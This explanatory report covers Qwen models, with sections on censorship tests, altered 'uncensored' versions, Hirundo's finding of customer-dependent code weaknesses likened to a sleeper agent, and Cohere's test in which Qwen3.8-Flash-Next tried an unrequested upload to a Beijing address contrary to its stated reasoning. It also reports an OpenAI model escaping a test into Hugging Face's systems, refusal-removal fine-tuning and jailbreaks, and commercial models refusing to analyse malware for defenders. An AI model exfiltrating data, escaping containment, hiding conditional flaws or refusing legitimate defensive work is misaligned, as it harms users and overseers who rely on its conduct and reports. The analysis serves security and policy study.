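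SpeechMap, a public project that tests which subjects AI models will discuss, published results for Qwen3 on 1 May 2025, within days of the model's release. SpeechMap asked each model a fixed set of sensitive questions and had another AI model judge how openly it answered, according to the newsletter Lingua Sinica. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a community news digest, reports SpeechMap's finding that Qwen3's open-weight models broadly censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and sometimes in Finnish.

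SpeechMap also looked at versions of Chinese models that outsiders had altered. The digest's Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), reports that these versions improved clearly in English but only slightly in Chinese, so a developer who tested only in English could easily think the censorship was gone. According to Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025), many "uncensored" versions handled subjects sensitive in China better but were often worse on issues that matter more to Western users.

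Companies that altered later models report much larger improvements:

| Company | Parent model | What it counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Answers taking the Chinese government's position, on 803 English prompts | 22% | 0.9% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Censored, biased or propagandistic answers to 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
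| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Censored or government-aligned answers on the same test | 89.8% | 2.8% |

Only Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from July 2025, belongs to the Qwen3 generation. The percentages also measure different things. Interpretic and Nous started from the same model and got 86.7% and 22%, probably because they used different questions, languages and definitions of a bad answer.

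Interpretic's result is the clearest evidence that removing a model's censorship can leave most of its refusals of harmful requests in place. Its edit cut censored answers from 98 to 4, but the edited model still refused 95 of 100 harmful requests, compared with all 100 before. Interpretic calls the model "uncensored", so a keyword search like the one 10a Labs ran could pick up similar models that still refuse to help with crimes.

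The questions came from a paper in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, but Interpretic did not say which AI model judged the answers or mention any human checks. It described its method only as a "targeted weight edit". The company warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

Nous Research was more open, and its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) links to the altered model, the test and the training data, so outsiders can repeat the work. Nous used ordinary fine-tuning, training the model twice on the same set of about 26 million tokens. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary, the model's score for factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. The model now rarely takes the Chinese government's side, but its answers are still far from reliable. Nous's stated aim was to "reinforce Western values", so a low score for supporting Chinese government positions doesn't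 make the model neutral. Nous published no results in Chinese, the language in which SpeechMap had found that earlier altered models improved least.

### Does the customer's name change the code?

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and alters open-weight models, claims that the political slant also affects the code the model writes. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), it had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private text, and changed only the customer named in the instructions. Hirundo then ran ready-made attacks on the finished applications and counted each one as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded.

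Attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Luria reports this 11-point gap as a relative increase of 19%. In a separate comparison, nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer. Asking for secure code didn't help, as 74% of the US contractor's applications were exploitable even with that instruction, against 59% of the neutral customer's.

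Hirundo chose this task because it had the clearest gap in a small sample of eleven tasks, which makes the result less impressive. The company built 190 applications for each contractor, and an 11-point gap between groups of that size has a p-value of about 0.02. If Hirundo used the same runs to choose the task and measure the gap, a gap that large would appear by chance in at least one of the eleven tasks about a fifth of the time. If it ran new tests after choosing, the gap is probably real for this task but may not appear in others.

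Earlier tests by Booz Allen (2026), an American government contractor, provide some outside support. The company ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, varying who the user appeared to be. Luria reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for the US government, with the largest increase, 130%, in Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo's figure was much lower, at 19%, but Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit.

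Hirundo says its altered Qwen3-Coder no longer shows any of the three main gaps at a statistically significant level. But in another comparison, the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Luria likens the original model to a "sleeper agent" that behaves normally until a trigger appears, but the company concedes in an appendix that it can't tell from the study whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

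Hirundo and Interpretic publish altered models, so each has an interest in showing that the original is flawed and its own version works. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of either company's results by 1 November 2026, and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. Hirundo's 500 political questions were also not accessible on that date.

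Hirundo has since reported that political restrictions carry over into products built on Qwen. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, tested small models that decide which requests an AI system should allow. Several built on Qwen were more likely to restrict a request if it concerned China. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model scored requests about China 16 points higher than comparable ones about other places. Hirundo's patches reduced the bias by 46% to 82% across 17 models.

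## Qwen3 in the arguments over Chinese open-weight models

When Qwen3 came out, Western companies already doubted whether they could rely on a model trained in China, and Hirundo's results bear on that doubt. Commentators also cite Qwen3, or Chinese models like it, when they argue about misuse, how much danger one more open model adds, and what governments should do. Many of them mean Chinese models in general, and a widely reported security incident involved a Qwen3.8 model from 2026.

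### Can a company trust a model trained in China?

About a week after Qwen3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects that far more Western companies than people realised were avoiding open models from Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. He wrote that some would not use these models even on their own servers. Lambert was describing both families, not Qwen3 in particular, and admitted that his evidence was hearsay.

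According to Lambert, the companies worried mainly about what the models would write. A model might introduce Chinese official views into a company's business, or produce code with a hidden security flaw. Companies were less concerned about data leaks, since weights alone cannot reveal anything to their makers. Testing can find security flaws but can't prove that there are none, and Lambert saw no way for Chinese developers to reassure customers fully without publishing their training data. He thought the models of the time were very likely safe, but many people expected that to change as AI became more important in geopolitics, so a large company could reasonably avoid them.

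The missing training data can't be the whole explanation, because American developers of open-weight models usually withhold theirs too. Distrust of the Chinese government sets the Chinese models apart. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago, quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, says that American restrictions on models typically serve safety and are open to public debate, while China's come from the state and allow no appeal. Wang also argues that political censorship shapes the training data as a whole, which can make a model less reliable on other subjects. Hirundo's finding that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for some customers is consistent with this, but doesn't show what caused the weakness.

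Many companies have since decided to use Chinese models despite the doubt. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models for questions about orders and subscriptions, not about Taiwan. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, found that American companies, from large technology firms to start-ups, were widely adopting Chinese open models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model.

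Lambert had said that in 2025 companies encouraged experiments with Chinese models but balked at deploying them. Qwen's large share of downloads and derivatives is compatible with this, since it could come mostly from experiments.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The company had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026, on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security work. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware downloads and could run commands on the test machine.

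The model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools were installed and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, although it had just concluded in its written reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

Cohere presents the incident as a challenge to the belief that data can't leave a company that runs the weights on its own servers. Lambert's point about weights still holds, since a file of weights can't send data, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can, whoever made the model. Lambert had warned in the same post that models that run code on a company's systems would be a more immediate worry.

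There is little evidence that anyone intended the upload attempt. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) points out that the model sent no user data and that the storage address did not exist. A spy would probably have used a working address, though someone else could still register this one and collect whatever arrives. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and running the same prompt again produced a normal detection rule. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers cited by TechCrunch think a leftover from training is more likely than espionage, but Cohere says it can't tell. Separately, the testing company Vals AI found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China, though it saw related behaviour in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

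The fault is rare, but a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see around 100 such attempts to connect to Beijing servers, according to 林 (2026) in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*. A company that monitors its agents by reading their reasoning would have had no warning of this fault.

Cohere also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells its own models for private use and competes with Alibaba. It did publish the raw record and a script for reproducing the test, so outsiders can check its account. But *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its co-founder Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models in general "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which goes further than the evidence. The published case concerns Qwen3.8, and the finding can't be extended to the Qwen3 models of 2025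 without testing them. Alibaba had not answered press questions by the next day, when *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (KIberblick, 2026) reported more than three million downloads of the model.

Companies can protect themselves against this kind of fault without settling who or what caused it. An agent that can reach only approved addresses can't upload files to an unknown server.

### Misuse after release

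The misuse argument starts from the fact that developers who publish a model's weights give up control over its users, including those who want to do harm. Hall's September 2026 Scientific American article, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes how Chinese open-weight models expose the limits of relying on that control. It discusses Chinese models generally and does not single out Qwen3.

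The argument works only if a model's refusals are easy to remove and its copies are practically impossible to recall. Both are true of Qwen3. The model must also be able to help someone do serious harm that they could not otherwise have done, and this is much less certain.

Capability has also changed the most since 2025. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws on its own, and initially limited access to selected organisations. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that open-weight models were approaching the same kind of cyber and biological risks. In July 2026, however, British and American government testers assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*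 (Webster, 2026) reports that they rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive capability. Qwen3 is older than these models and its most downloaded versions are far smaller, so the misuse argument has less force against it than against the large Chinese models of 2026.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, thinks the debate focuses too much on the model. Ghosh told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent is allowed to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, similarly attributes much of the danger to the software that turns a chatbot into an agent that can open files and run code.

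Cohere's test illustrates Ghosh's point, since isolation stopped the upload when there was no warning in the model's reasoning. But these protections only work for operators who want them, and a criminal running an uncensored Qwen3 decides what permissions it gets. The useful safeguards against that person are the ones that potential victims and their suppliers control, such as well-patched software. Ghosh's employer also hosts most of these models and has an interest in moving attention away from the weights.

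### What one more open model adds

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable AI away from malicious users. He told Hall that once comparable models are freely available, those users can get them elsewhere. His argument about marginal risk applied to open models generally, but OpenAI had already used Qwen3 to make a similar case for releasing a model of its own.

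In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and over a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

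Qwen3 Thinking was one of three Chinese open models that the team used for comparison in biology, alongside DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. It was probably the version of Qwen3-235B that Alibaba released in July 2025, not the April original, because OpenAI says that it came out partway through the testing. The team used jailbreak prompts to get past its refusals. These were the results for the version of gpt-oss trained to be dangerous:

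| Biology test | What the model has to do | Human expert score | How the altered gpt-oss compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Within the margin of error of all three Chinese models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% (experts' most common answers) | About the same as Kimi K2 |
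| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Significantly better than all three |

Qwen3 was therefore about as good as the altered gpt-oss at answering written questions about biological threats, and worse at working out why an unpublished laboratory procedure had failed. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model fell short of the expert scores on both troubleshooting tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it concluded that Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were already so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in this area.

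The comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with Qwen3, because Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but gave Qwen3 neither. They expected this to favour gpt-oss, so the results are more convincing where Qwen3 matched it. Qwen3 was not included in the hacking tests, which compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's o3. It was also missing from the biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, which finished before Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in finding that the marginal risk was small. However, it asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

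If each developer compares its model only with the best one already public, the added risk from each release can look small while the total keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and urge developers to weigh absolute risk as well. By that measure, the altered gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

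Open models also have benefits. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hall doesn't name the model, so the case supports Chinese open models in general, not Qwen in particular.

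An American company could have met the same need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. Foerster says some providers already do this for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. The episode is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how it compares with the help that criminals get from the same models.

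### How Alibaba reports on safety

Some Chinese developers have published more about safety than Alibaba did in its report on Qwen3. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford compared the documentation of four Chinese model families. DeepSeek eventually published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 with a 12-page safety report, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations. For Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, the comparison lists only detailed benchmark results.

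This comparison covers only documentation, and Alibaba's later Qwen3Guard report did include safety measurements for Qwen3-4B. But outsiders can judge only what developers publish, and Alibaba's disclosure practices had not obviously improved by August 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Alibaba had launched its new flagship without a technical report or a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's limits and safety tests.

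### Washington's options

The American government has tried to compete with Chinese open models as well as to restrict them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values", but left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss a few weeks later. Lambert had argued in May 2025 that there was a commercial opening for such models, because companies unwilling to use Qwen or DeepSeek lacked a good alternative with an equally permissive licence.

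Most of the restrictions have named DeepSeek. ChinaFile reports that several federal agencies and state governments barred employees from using it on official devices, and that Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan adopted similar policies. A House committee accused DeepSeek of copying American models, spreading propaganda and passing user data through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company. By October 2026, according to 林, the Department of Homeland Security had asked federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's models off their purchasing lists.

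Much of this concerns DeepSeek's own app and website. According to their privacy policy, the company stores personal data in China. The reasoning doesn't fully apply to Qwen3 running on an American company's computers. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to look closely at how people deploy these models. A government can stop its staff from using an app or refuse to buy products built on a given model, but it can't do much about copies of Qwen3 that people have already downloaded. A purchasing rule also works only if suppliers know and disclose which parent model they used.

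Stoica's objection is also weaker against an agreement between the American and Chinese governments than against American rules alone. Hall expected Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss AI safety when they met in September 2026.

### Beijing's balance

China's government has encouraged open-source AI since at least its national AI plan of 2017. In a December 2025 brief, Meinhardt and colleagues found that it has done so mainly by creating favourable conditions, with little direct subsidy for the companies that publish open models. The government also presents open models abroad as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. They warned that its support might not last and could end quickly after a serious accident or a threat to national security.

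Webster, writing in August 2026, thinks Beijing wants both openness and security in AI and has not decided how to balance them. In a speech at a Shanghai AI conference that July, Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and some observers thought this settled the matter. Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was about risk, security and control, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against losing control of AI.

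Beijing gains from its policy of allowing open releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring foreign Qwen users to Alibaba's cloud business. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Witzke told Shen that China might come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release openly.

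Alibaba has made its licences more restrictive for some models, for reasons that may be purely commercial. The Stanford brief had described Qwen3's Apache licence as part of a move towards fewer restrictions. In August 2026 Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence and released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under its own Qwen Community License. The Qwen3 models of 2025 keep their original terms.
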